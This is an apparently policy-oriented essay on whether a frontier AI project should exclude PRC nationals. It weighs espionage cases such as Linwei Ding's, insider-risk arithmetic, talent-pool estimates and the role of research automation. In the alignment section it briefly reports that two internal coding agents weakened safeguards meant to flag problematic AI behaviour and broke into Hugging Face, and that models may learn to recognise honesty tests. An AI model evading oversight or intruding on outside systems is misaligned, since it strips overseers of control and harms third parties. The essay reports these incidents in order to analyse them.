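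The damage could also be permanent, because nobody can take the knowledge back once a rival has copied a model's weights or learned which training method worked. A few good leaks can matter a great deal, as they did for East Germany. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh 2021) describes a study in which the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched East German intelligence reports to the West German industries they concerned. They estimated that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain. The returns eventually fell to almost nothing because East German industry was too primitive to use what its spies sent. Chinese labs already train competitive models, so they probably wouldn't have that difficulty.

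American officials have argued for years that Chinese students and researchers pose a security risk. In February 2018 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said that China was using professors, scientists and students to gather intelligence and was "exploiting the very open research and development environment that we have". That August Donald Trump called "almost every student that comes over to this country" from China a spy. Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* quotes both remarks. In 2020 Senators Tom Cotton and Marsha Blackburn proposed denying Chinese nationals visas for graduate study in science and engineering.

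### Linwei Ding and later cases

The best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined the company as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents described hardware and software for training large models: Google's custom AI chips, its custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The Justice Department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

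In 2022 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, promising to help China match the best computing infrastructure in the world.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). To prove economic espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that they had not shown this and threw out those seven counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing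 AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September, a US court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing to reinstate the espionage counts, according to WGAU's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme that had given it seed money and on three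 related Chinese entities. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

A ban on PRC nationals would have kept Ding out. A background check in 2019 probably wouldn't have, since the thefts began three years later. In that respect the case supports the argument for exclusion. It doesn't support the argument from coercion, because he seems to have wanted to get rich, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone threatened him or his family.

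Cheaper measures might also have stopped Ding. Prosecutors said in 2024 that he had pasted Google's material into a note-taking app, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from his work laptop. They also said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. A company that blocked uploads to personal accounts and checked who was using its badges would have had a good chance of catching him.

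An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges, so even before the ruling there had been only one. The next technology case to attract much attention involved Iran. In February 2026 prosecutors charged two former Google workers, the sisters Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that the 14 counts concern the Tensor processor in Google's Pixel phones, which has little to do with frontier AI. There is no verdict yet.

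The three had different immigration statuses, so their case is useful for comparing citizenship rules. Poddar (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley engineers charged in Google trade secrets transfer to Iran* that the indictment describes all of them as Iranian nationals, but Samaneh Ghandali had become a US citizen, Khosravi was a permanent resident and Soroor Ghandali was on a student visa. The table adds Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California who pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology. The Justice Department says Gong transferred more than 3,600 files and received 46 months in prison, about four times Ding's sentence. In the table, "In" means the rule would let the person apply, and the listed-country column assumes that both China and Iran are on the list.

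| Person | Status | Listed-country | US-person | Citizens-only, US-led project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linwei Ding | Chinese national | Out | Out, unless he had a green card | Out |
| Samaneh Ghandali (charged) | Naturalized US citizen | Depends on how the rule treats dual citizens | In | In |
| Mohammadjavad Khosravi (charged) | Iranian national with a green card | Out | In | Out |
| Soroor Ghandali (charged) | Iranian national on a student visa | Out | Out | Out |
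| Chenguang Gong | Dual US and Chinese citizen | Depends on how the rule treats dual citizens | In | In |

The Justice Department calls Gong a dual citizen, although Chinese law does not recognise dual nationality. A listed-country rule would therefore need to define how to treat people whom only one of the two countries counts as citizens.

### How often has the US caught spies born in China?

Five people are far too few to estimate a risk from. The best base rates come from Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration. Nowrasteh compiled a list of 1,485 people whom US authorities identified as having spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. It includes thefts from companies as well as from the government. Just over half of the cases are arms-export violations, some by people who sold guns to Mexican drug cartels, so the table shows the results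 with and without the arms-export cases.

| | All cases | Without arms-export cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies born in the United States | 583 | 296 |
| Spies born in China | 184 | 121 |
| Yearly chance of being an identified spy, US-born | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 in 25.8 million |
| Yearly chance of being an identified spy, China-born | 1 in 403,589 | 1 in 613,723 |
| China-born risk relative to US-born | 32 times | 42 times |

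A person born in China was therefore at least 30 times as likely as a native-born American to appear on the list, but both risks are tiny. According to Simon, 372,000 students from China were enrolled in American universities in 2019 alone, about 2,000 times the number of China-born spies Nowrasteh found in 30 years.

The ratio is probably too high for colleagues at an AI lab. Nowrasteh compared everyone born in China with everyone born in America, including children, retired people and millions of workers with no access to trade secrets. Chinese immigrants are more likely than the average American to work in research or engineering, where such access is more common. Comparing engineers with engineers would remove the part of the difference due to occupation.

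Prosecutors' priorities affect the count too. The authorities identified 17 China-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. Some of that increase must be real, but the government was also looking harder. In the mid-1990s it rarely prosecuted Israeli spying, although officials thought there was a lot of it. A low count for an allied country may therefore only mean that the government brought few cases.

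The true ratio could be higher or lower because the list omits undetected spies. Nowrasteh thinks many of China's spies are experts in their own professions but amateurs at espionage, and get caught because they make mistakes. If so, the list overstates China's share compared with countries that use trained officers. But it would also omit skilled Chinese spies. Many of the commercial cases also have little to do with national security. The Cato Institute cites a Chinese immigrant indicted for stealing the formula for a coating inside Coca-Cola cans.

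The data are also organised by country of birth, so the 184 include naturalised US citizens, whom a citizenship rule would let in. Of the 276 people on the list who spied for China, roughly four in ten were born elsewhere, including 65 native-born Americans, and a ban on everyone born in China would not have stopped them from applying.

Chinese ancestry by itself did not predict spying. Americans of Chinese descent made up about 1.1% of the US population and about 0.9% of the native-born spies, or five people. Extending suspicion to Chinese Americans would offend a project's loyal staff without improving its security.

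Nowrasteh concludes that the danger is too small to justify banning travel and immigration from China, but large enough to justify continuing to exclude individuals who pose a threat. He weighs ordinary thefts against the economic value of a whole population of immigrants. The planners of a frontier AI project would be protecting something much more valuable than what those thefts take, so they could accept his figures and still want a stricter rule.

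### A worked example

Suppose a project employs 1,000 people, 250 of them PRC nationals. Suppose also that over the life of the project, one in 500 of the PRC nationals and one in 5,000 of the other employees would pass the project's secrets to a foreign government. Both rates are invented, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter.

The expected number of insiders is 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5, among the PRC nationals and 750 ÷ 5,000, or 0.15, among the others. The total is 0.65, which gives about a 48% chance of at least one insider. If the project bars the PRC nationals and leaves their jobs empty, the expected number falls by 77% to 0.15, and the chance of at least one insider falls to 14%.

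A real project would fill most of those jobs. If it filled all 250, the replacements would carry the ordinary risk, so the expected number of leakers would be 0.2, a reduction of 69%. To achieve this, the project would turn away 250 people, and on average 249.5 of them would never have leaked anything.

Alternatively, the project could keep everyone and use vetting that catches half of all insiders, whatever their citizenship. That would leave 0.325 expected insiders. Using both measures would leave 0.1.

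In the next table, the risk for other staff stays at 1 in 5,000 and the risk for PRC nationals varies. Each figure is the expected number of insiders, and the two columns with a ban assume that the project fills the vacancies.

| Risk for a PRC national, relative to a colleague | No measures | Vetting only | Ban only | Ban and vetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
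| 3 times | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 5 times | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 10 times | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 30 times | 1.65 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Vetting and a ban are equally effective when a PRC national is five times as risky as a colleague. At lower ratios, vetting prevents more leaks and lets the project keep most of the 250 people, while at higher ratios the ban prevents more leaks. To do as well as the ban, vetting would have to catch 69% of insiders at ten times the risk and 88% at 30 times. The ratio of 32, taken at face value, would therefore be a good reason to prefer a ban. For colleagues in similar jobs, a ratio between three and ten seems more likely, and in that range the choice depends on how good the vetting is.

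The percentage by which a ban reduces the risk depends only on the ratio *r* and the share *s* of staff who are PRC nationals. If the project replaces the people it excludes, the reduction is (*r* − 1)*s* ÷ (1 + (*r* − 1)*s*). The overall level of risk cancels out, so a ban can remove most of a small risk. Under the original assumptions, the project turns away about 560 PRC nationals for every insider it avoids. If it already vets its staff, that rises to about 1,100, because vetting would have caught half of those insiders anyway. If every risk were also ten times lower, it would be about 11,000.

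One in 500 over a five-year project is a pessimistic assumption by historical standards, about 160 times the rate at which the authorities identified China-born spies in the general population. A much higher rate makes sense for people who work every day with secrets China badly wants, but the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

The calculation also treats spying as random, with a fixed chance for each employee, but an intelligence service chooses whom to approach. If it could recruit only two or three people at a project, hiring more PRC nationals might not increase the number of spies. A ban would remove the people the service could most easily pressure, and the service would then try somebody else, perhaps a naturalized citizen with family in China or an American with debts. Only some of those attempts would fail, so the true reduction would be smaller than the table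 shows.

### Spies whom a ban would let in

Historians have identified four Soviet spies at the Manhattan Project's Los Alamos laboratory. Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer were native-born Americans. Klaus Fuchs, a refugee from Germany who had become a British citizen, came with the British team. A rule admitting only American citizens would have excluded Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the most, but not the other three. A rule that also admitted citizens of allied countries would have excluded none of them.

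Hall was a 19-year-old physicist when he approached the Soviets in 1944. Nobody had threatened him, and he later said he had feared what would happen if the United States alone had atomic weapons. A project meant to give one country control of superintelligence might well create similar doubts among its own citizens, and checking their citizenship would not reveal those doubts.

Americans have also spied for foreign powers outside the atomic bomb project. In 1985 the authorities arrested 11 Americans for espionage, including John Walker, a former Navy man who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for years. As a result, the Defense Department set up PERSEREC, its personnel security research centre. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, a later Defense Department study found that two-thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered, that four-fifths had received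 no payment, and that coercion was becoming less important as a motive.

This is some evidence against the coercion argument, although the study covers Americans, not PRC nationals, who may be easier to threaten. Other findings in the study support the case for exclusion. Spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalized citizens with foreign ties and divided loyalties. About 65% of American spies were native-born, but naturalized people make up less than a tenth of US citizens, so they were heavily over-represented among the spies.

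Supporters can fairly reply that a ban doesn't have to stop every spy to be worth having. The cases of Hall and Walker show that a project would still need to watch the citizens it employs, but they don't show that a ban would be useless.

Naturalized citizens from China are a more serious problem for the coercion argument, because the threat depends on where a person's relatives live, not on their passport. Someone who became an American last year no longer has a citizen's duties under Chinese law, but any parents still in China are no safer. Suppose 100 of the other 750 employees are naturalized citizens from China with the same 1 in 500 risk. The project then starts with 0.83 expected insiders. Banning PRC nationals without replacing them reduces that number by 60% instead of 77%, or by 54% if they are replaced.

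To be consistent, a government that accepted the coercion argument would have to consider excluding Americans with relatives in China too. But US law generally forbids employers from rejecting citizens because of their national origin. Vetting can consider relatives in China without a blanket rule, as security clearance investigations do, and it could treat a naturalized citizen and a green card holder with similar families the same way.

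A US-person rule fits the argument even less well. By the earlier estimates, a quarter to just over half of the PRC nationals in the example would hold green cards and could join, so the same share of the risk from PRC nationals would remain. The rule would also turn away British and Indian colleagues, whose assumed risk is a tenth as high.

### Theft without an employee

Some ways of obtaining a lab's secrets don't require an insider. Hackers can try to copy a model's weights from abroad, and a rival can use distillation with only an account. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports that the White House has accused China of industrial-scale distillation. It adds that recent enforcement has focused on hardware, with a Super Micro co-founder charged over server exports to China and an Nvidia employee detained in Taiwan over chip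 smuggling.

These routes reduce the share of the total danger that a ban can remove. Suppose the project in the worked example also faces one expected serious theft by hackers, which brings its expected leaks to 1.65. A ban with replacements prevents 0.45 of them, or 27%. Money spent on computer security might prevent more, without the project losing any researchers.

However, insiders know which experiments failed and why a team chose one method over another, and much of that is never written down where hackers could steal it. Insiders can also help hackers get in. Better computer security could make the insider risk more important, because a foreign intelligence service has more reason to recruit the project's staff when hacking the project is harder.

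### What barred staff take with them

A ban that applies to existing employees could itself cause leaks. If the project in the example dismissed its 250 PRC nationals while other American labs could still hire them, about 12 to 38 would end up in China, based on the earlier guess of 5% to 15%, and would take what they remembered with them. By comparison, the ban would have prevented less than half of one insider on average.

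A former employee usually does less damage than an active spy, because a spy can keep sending new secrets while a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. Most people who change jobs also do not hand over documents. But if even one in 50 of those who left for China gave a new employer something important, the expected number of serious leaks would be 0.25 to 0.75, which could cancel the benefit of the ban. If the government also ended their visas, several times as many would go to China.

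A project can avoid most of this by applying the rule only to new applicants, who know none of its secrets. That would not work for a project that takes over existing labs, because many of the people it excluded would already know how the best models work. Suspicion can also drive away people the rule allows to stay, as it did during the China Initiative, and resentment might make a few who stay more willing to reveal secrets.

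### Barring people from a few jobs

In Brookings' *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, experts disagree about whether the United States should be more open or more closed to China. Simon accepts that theft and illicit technology transfer are real, but calls nationality-based exclusion "strategic self-harm" and prefers openness with tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas. Much of Simon's argument concerns universities and the national supply of researchers, so it applies less strongly to a single project with 1,000 employees, which could bar PRC nationals without much affecting how many Chinese students come to America.

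Controlling a few sensitive areas still works inside a project. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 jobs let someone copy the raw weights, and PRC nationals hold ten of them. Moving those ten people to other work would protect the weights from direct copying by PRC nationals. It would affect 4% as many people as a full ban, and the project would keep their skills. It would do much less to protect training methods, which most of the researchers need to understand to do their jobs.

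## How much talent would each kind of project gain or lose?

Of every 100 top-tier AI researchers, about 37 work in China, 32 in the United States, 26 in allied countries and five elsewhere. The Chinese and American figures come from The Economist, based on a random sample of 600 NeurIPS papers in 2025. The split of the remaining 31 is estimated from its country counts for lead authors. The allied figure would be 23 without Switzerland, Israel, Austria and Ireland, which have no mutual-defence treaty with the United States.

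The estimates below assume that each project hires only people who already work in its member countries. A US-led project with an open rule could also recruit in London or Beijing, so its true pool is somewhat larger.

### A US-led project

Of the 32 researchers in the United States, about 35% (roughly 11 people) took a first degree in China, 35% (11) in the United States and 30% (10) elsewhere. Suppose 70% of each foreign-educated group are still foreign nationals. A listed-country rule against China would then remove about eight people (70% of 11.2) and leave 24. A citizens-only rule would remove about 15 (70% of all 20.8 foreign-educated people) and leave 17.

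The earlier estimate for the share who are not US citizens ran from about 65% to 90%, and the answer moves with it.

| Foreign-educated researchers who are not US citizens | Left under a listed-country rule | Left under a citizens-only rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 25 | 18 |
| 70% | 24 | 17 |
| 80% | 23 | 15 |
| 90% | 22 | 13 |

A project loses about one more person for each extra ten percentage points under the listed-country rule, and about two more under the citizens-only rule. The top rows suit experienced staff, and the bottom rows suit NeurIPS authors as a whole, who include many students.

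The effect of a US-person rule depends on how many researchers hold green cards, which is harder to estimate. If 45% of the foreign-educated have neither a green card nor citizenship, the rule leaves 23 people (plausible range 19 to 26). It would therefore exclude about as many people as the listed-country rule, but nearly half of them would be Indians, Europeans and others whom nobody had proposed to keep out.

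The citizens-only figures are slightly too high, because some people with American first degrees are foreign nationals who arrived at 18. If one in ten of these graduates is a foreign national, the rule removes one more person.

### An allied-only project

Adding the allies brings the pool to 58 under an open rule. With only the nine founding members in Forethought's design, it would be about 50, because the eight partner countries have 18 of the allies' 26.

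Laboratories in London, Toronto and Zurich also employ PRC nationals, so a listed-country rule would exclude people outside the United States as well. About 51 of the original 100 researchers have Chinese first degrees. About 35 of those work in China and 11 in the United States, which leaves about five elsewhere. If four of the five are in allied countries and 70% of those four are still PRC nationals, the rule removes three people there and eight in the United States, leaving the project with 47.

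Estimating the effect of a rule that admits only citizens of member countries takes more guesswork. Suppose half of the ten US-based researchers with first degrees from neither China nor the United States come from allied countries. Suppose also that four people working in allied countries come from places such as India and Iran, in addition to the four from China. Then about 24 of the 58 come from outside the member countries. If 70% of those 24 have not become citizens of a member country, the rule bars 17 people and leaves 41. It leaves 42 if the share is 65% and 36 if it is 90%.

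India loses most from this rule relative to what it contributes. Its nationals would be outside the project because it is not a treaty ally. If Indians are still about a quarter of the US-based researchers from third countries, they account for two or three of the 32, and most of them lack US citizenship. Indian membership would therefore add two or three people, nearly all of them already in the United States. Counting researchers by where they work would put the gain near zero, because The Economist's counts place only about 0.5 of every 100 top researchers in India itself.

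| Rule | US-led | Allied-only | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 32 | 58 | up to 100 |
| Listed-country (China) | 24 | 47 | does not apply |
| Citizens-only | 17 | 41 | about 89 |

The joint figure under a citizens-only rule is based on China, the United States and all the allies being members. It excludes the five people who work outside these countries and about six citizens of non-member countries who work inside them.

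In these numbers, the choice of partners affects the size of the talent pool more than the choice of rule. An allied-only project that bars PRC nationals still has a pool almost 50% larger than a US-led project that bars nobody. Bringing in the allies adds 26 people to an American project, while lifting a ban on PRC nationals adds eight. Washington could do both. A US-person rule would undo the gain from including allies, because it would exclude nearly everyone they bring.

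These figures are for 2025, and the American position is weakening. The Economist calculates that if the past decade's trend continues, top researchers based in China could outnumber those based in the United States by two to one in 2028.

### The same sum for alignment researchers

No equivalent head count exists for alignment researchers, so most of the inputs here are guesses. China produces 12% of safety papers and 16% of the most-cited ones, so perhaps 15 of every 100 alignment researchers work there. If two-thirds of the rest work in the United States, that is 57 people. The remaining 28 might reasonably be split into 25 in allied countries and three elsewhere.

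We guess that 18% of the 57 in the United States have Chinese first degrees (half the share in machine learning), 47% have American ones and 35% come from other countries. We assume that two-thirds of that last group are from allied countries. We also assume that five of the 25 in the allied countries come from outside the membership, including two from China. The 70% figure stays the same.

| Rule | US-led | Allied-only | Joint |
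| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 57 | 82 | up to 100 |
| Listed-country (China) | 50 | 73 | does not apply |
| Citizens-only | 36 | 67 | about 90 |

On these guesses, a US-led project that bans PRC nationals loses about one in eight of its alignment researchers, compared with one in four across the whole field. If the Chinese-educated share is the same in alignment as in machine learning, the ban leaves 43 and the loss is also one in four. A citizens-only rule causes a large loss in either case, because it also excludes Europeans and Canadians.

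Moving from an allied-only project to a joint one adds 42 people to a pool of 58 for AI research in general, an increase of 72%. For alignment, it adds 18 people to a pool of 82, an increase of 22%. The extra people would mostly be good at making models more capable, but some would also help alignment, since alignment teams in a frontier lab rely on the same engineers as the lab's other teams.

### Who would fill the empty places?

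A project would hire only a fraction of the researchers available to it. About 25,700 people wrote papers for NeurIPS in 2025, and 32% of them, or roughly 8,200, were in the United States. A project might want a core team of 300, or perhaps 2,000 researchers if it absorbed several labs. When it bars someone, it hires the next-best candidate instead.

The table shows how far down the list a project would have to go, assuming that ability is spread evenly across nationalities, managers can rank people correctly and everyone offered a job accepts.

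| Rule | Eligible authors in the US | To fill 300 places | To fill 2,000 places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 8,200 | Top 4% | Top 24% |
| Listed-country (China) | 6,200 | Top 5% | Top 32% |
| Citizens-only | 4,500 | Top 7% | Top 45% |

The listed-country rule has little effect on the small team. The team's weakest hire comes from the top 5% of eligible researchers instead of the top 4%, a difference few managers could detect in an interview. This is the best argument that exclusion does little harm, and it agrees with the evidence from American mathematics in the 1990s.

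A project can be less selective as it grows and as more people turn it down. Many eligible researchers would refuse to work on a secure site under constant monitoring. Others would object to the project's purpose or prefer to stay at a university. If only half would join, every percentage in the last two columns doubles. A project with 2,000 places and a citizens-only rule would then need about 89% of the willing candidates, leaving it little room to choose among them. If only a third would join, it could not fill its places from this pool.

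The real list could be longer or shorter than this, since the count of conference authors misses many lab engineers and includes many students.

### When does a small cut in people become a large cut in output?

The answer depends mostly on whether people's contributions add up or multiply. Suppose a rule removes the people in *m* of a team's *n* equally important jobs, and each replacement does the job a fraction *q* as well as the person they replaced.

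If the jobs are independent, the team's output is the sum of its members' outputs, and the fraction lost is (*m* ÷ *n*) × (1 − *q*). With ten jobs, three replacements and *q* at 0.9, the team loses 3% of its output.

If every job has to go well for the project to work, output is the product of the parts, and the loss is 1 − *q*<sup>*m*</sup>. The same three replacements then reduce output by 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

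Frontier AI includes both kinds of work. Fifty people running separate small experiments are close to the additive case, because if five of them are slightly worse, the project gets slightly fewer good results. A large training run is closer to the multiplicative case, because a serious mistake at any stage can spoil the result, whether in cleaning the data, keeping thousands of chips working together or noticing that the model has begun to learn the wrong thing.

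Both formulas give a loss of zero when replacements are just as good, so the loss depends on *q*, which measures how good the replacement is. *q* may be 0.98 for a programmer who maintains an evaluation tool and 0.5 for the only person who understands why a method failed two years ago.

The best people are the hardest to replace, and a rule that excludes people by nationality will usually exclude some of them. Suppose five people in the United States could lead a line of research, and their backgrounds match those of the wider pool. A listed-country rule removes 24.5% of that pool, so the chance that it bars at least one of the five is 1 − 0.755⁵, or about 75%. The chance that it bars all five is under 0.1%. With the lower rate guessed for alignment, the chance of losing at least one is about 50%. The project would therefore often lose a leader, but it would rarely lose the whole line of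 research unless only one person knew it well, as can happen in alignment.

Careers are also very uneven. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, only five founded companies, three of them in the United States. An average over all 100 would be a poor guide to the effect of losing Moonshot's founder.

A project also loses work while new members learn what the team already knows. Suppose a replacement's output rises steadily from zero to its full level over a year, which loses half a year's work. If a project replaces 24.5% of its staff and lasts three years, it loses about 4% of its total work. Over ten years, the loss is about 1%. This estimate leaves out the time colleagues spend teaching. It applies only where a project takes over a working lab, because a project that hires everyone from scratch has to train its staff whatever their nationality.

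A listed-country rule at a US-led project would probably reduce output by a few per cent in ordinary jobs and could reduce it much more in a handful of leading ones. A citizens-only rule removes nearly twice as many people and makes the project hire from much further down its list of candidates. The head count of one in four is a poor guide to how much output the project would lose under either rule.

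### Does automated research make people matter less?

If AI systems do the research, it may not matter much who a project's human researchers are. That prospect was remote when most of the talent studies began, but the labs now report relevant figures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Part of the rise may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve models.

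The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked staff what they would sacrifice to keep their agents. The median respondent of 101 would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. That is more than the 25% of American researchers a listed-country rule would remove and slightly less than the 46% a citizens-only rule would. Taken at face value, this suggests that agents are already worth more to a lab than all its PRC nationals.

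The comparison is weaker evidence against the value of human talent than it looks. A researcher who imagines losing 40% of the team probably imagines losing the weakest 40%, but a nationality rule would also remove some of the best. The question was also hypothetical. And a project does not face this choice, because both it and its rivals would have agents with or without the ban.

The same respondents would give up only 30% of their computing power to keep the agents. If the two answers are comparable, they would rather lose a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their computing power. This supports the view that computing power limits a lab more than staff numbers do, at least at OpenAI, where the staff are very good.

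Suppose, as a simple model, that agents do a fraction *a* of the essential work almost instantly and people do the rest. Each person's output then rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *a*), so a researcher achieves twice as much when agents do half the work and ten times as much when they do 90%. People are still the bottleneck, so a project that loses a quarter of its researchers still loses a quarter of its output, which is now a far larger loss in absolute terms. The value of the human researchers collapses only when agents can do all the work.

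Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) also argue, in *Science at the Frontier*, that in science generally, faster work on some tasks may do little if other essential tasks remain slow. They studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the academics followed up to clarify, check or revise the result, and they did so more often when the work needed greater expertise. The study covered academics using a chatbot, so the proportions may not hold for a frontier lab with thousands of agents.

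Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives one indication of how close *a* is to one. The company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's report on the paper. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

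METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively credits AI with around 80% of the acceleration and saw no obvious bottleneck in the year ahead. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

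If Todd's extrapolation is right, a project that opened in 2028 would need few human researchers for ordinary work, so a nationality rule would do that work little harm. The rule would do more harm in the next year or two, because when research moves twice as fast, a project that spends six months replacing someone loses as much progress as it would have lost in a year before. People who expect automation soon therefore have some reason to think that human talent matters more now and much less later.

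### Judgment about alignment

People may stay necessary longest in alignment research. Researchers can train agents on capability work because its results can be scored, for example by how fast the code runs or how many questions the model answers correctly. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks of that sort. A lot of alignment research can't be scored this way. If a model passes every honesty test, it may be honest or it may have learned to recognise tests, and someone has to decide which explanation to believe and what experiment would distinguish them.

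Trust is also a problem, and making AI more capable doesn't solve it. An AI asked to check whether its successor is safe might share the successor's faults. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI described in an incident report of 20 October how two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Even if agents become better than people at designing alignment experiments, a project would want humans who understand the work well enough to catch such behaviour.

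The way OpenAI has deployed its researchers is consistent with this. The number of workweeks they spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. The company attributes the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of its agents' break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The increase shows where the company thought it needed people, but not that agents couldn't have done the work.

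In interviews, OpenAI researchers also criticised their agents' research judgment. They said people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed there, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the main phase of training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. That advantage seems to have shrunk noticeably between the two models, so a staffing plan that relies on it is risky.

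Some alignment work will also be automated early. AI agents can already search for ways round a model's safeguards or watch a training run for odd behaviour, because a person can easily confirm what they find. People would still have to decide which results to trust and when to stop, and a few dozen of them might make most of those decisions. Citizenship rules would then matter much less for the project as a whole, but about as much as they do now for that small group. A government that expects rapid automation could reasonably accept a ban on foreign nationals in most jobs and still want exceptions for senior alignment researchers.

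### What does a joint project's wider pool cost?

A joint project has three times the pool of a US-led one, but the extra candidates add little if most places can go to the next-best person with little loss of talent. To fill 2,000 places, an allied-only project under an open rule would need the top 13% of its pool, and a joint project the top 8%. That improvement is much smaller than the 72% increase in the number of candidates. Someone who argues that barring PRC nationals loses almost no talent cannot also argue that access to China's researchers would add a lot, and the reverse also holds.

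The pool would also be smaller in practice, because exit rules would let the Chinese government decide who could leave. If only a third of the 37 researchers in China were free and willing to take part, the total would be about 75, even if everyone else joined.

A joint project would have to weigh this modest gain against the difficulties of working together. If better selection raised output by 5%, but mistrust took two hours from every staff member's 40-hour week, the gain would disappear. An extra approval to see a colleague's code, a second security officer at a meeting and the care people take over what they say might be enough to use up those two hours.

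Mistrust is already common in ordinary American research. The Economist found that some Chinese researchers at AI meetings in the United States feel they must make clear they are not corporate spies. It also reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. In a joint project, each government would have stronger reasons for suspicion and might tell its own staff to hold back their best ideas, in which case the project would not get the knowledge it hired them for.

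Language would probably be a smaller problem. Chinese researchers publish in English at NeurIPS, and AI translates documents well. But more than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution traced had never worked or studied outside China, and fast technical arguments are hard in a second language. Staff would probably split into two groups that talk mostly among themselves. That would be especially bad for alignment work, where junior engineers need to be able to tell senior ones that something looks wrong.

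The hardest drawback to avoid is that many alignment methods also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, began partly as alignment research and later made chatbots good enough to sell. If a joint project shared methods like this and a member left after three years, that member's researchers would know how to build better models as well as safer ones, and the other members would have helped to train a competitor.

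That risk has to be compared with what those researchers would otherwise be doing. Under a US-led project, 68 of every 100 top researchers work somewhere else, including 37 in China, and many are trying to catch up. A joint project that really bound its members would turn much of that competition into shared work and could move more slowly. This benefit depends on whether China stops frontier training outside the project, which is more a question of verification than of hiring. It would hold even if Chinese engineers were no better than the next Americans on the list.

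A joint project limited to alignment would avoid part of the danger. It might employ a good share of the 15% of alignment researchers who work in China, without giving them access to either side's newest models. They could test open models and develop methods for detecting deception, and each country could then try the results on its own models. But the most important tests have to be run on the most capable models, and each government would still apply its own staffing rule to those.
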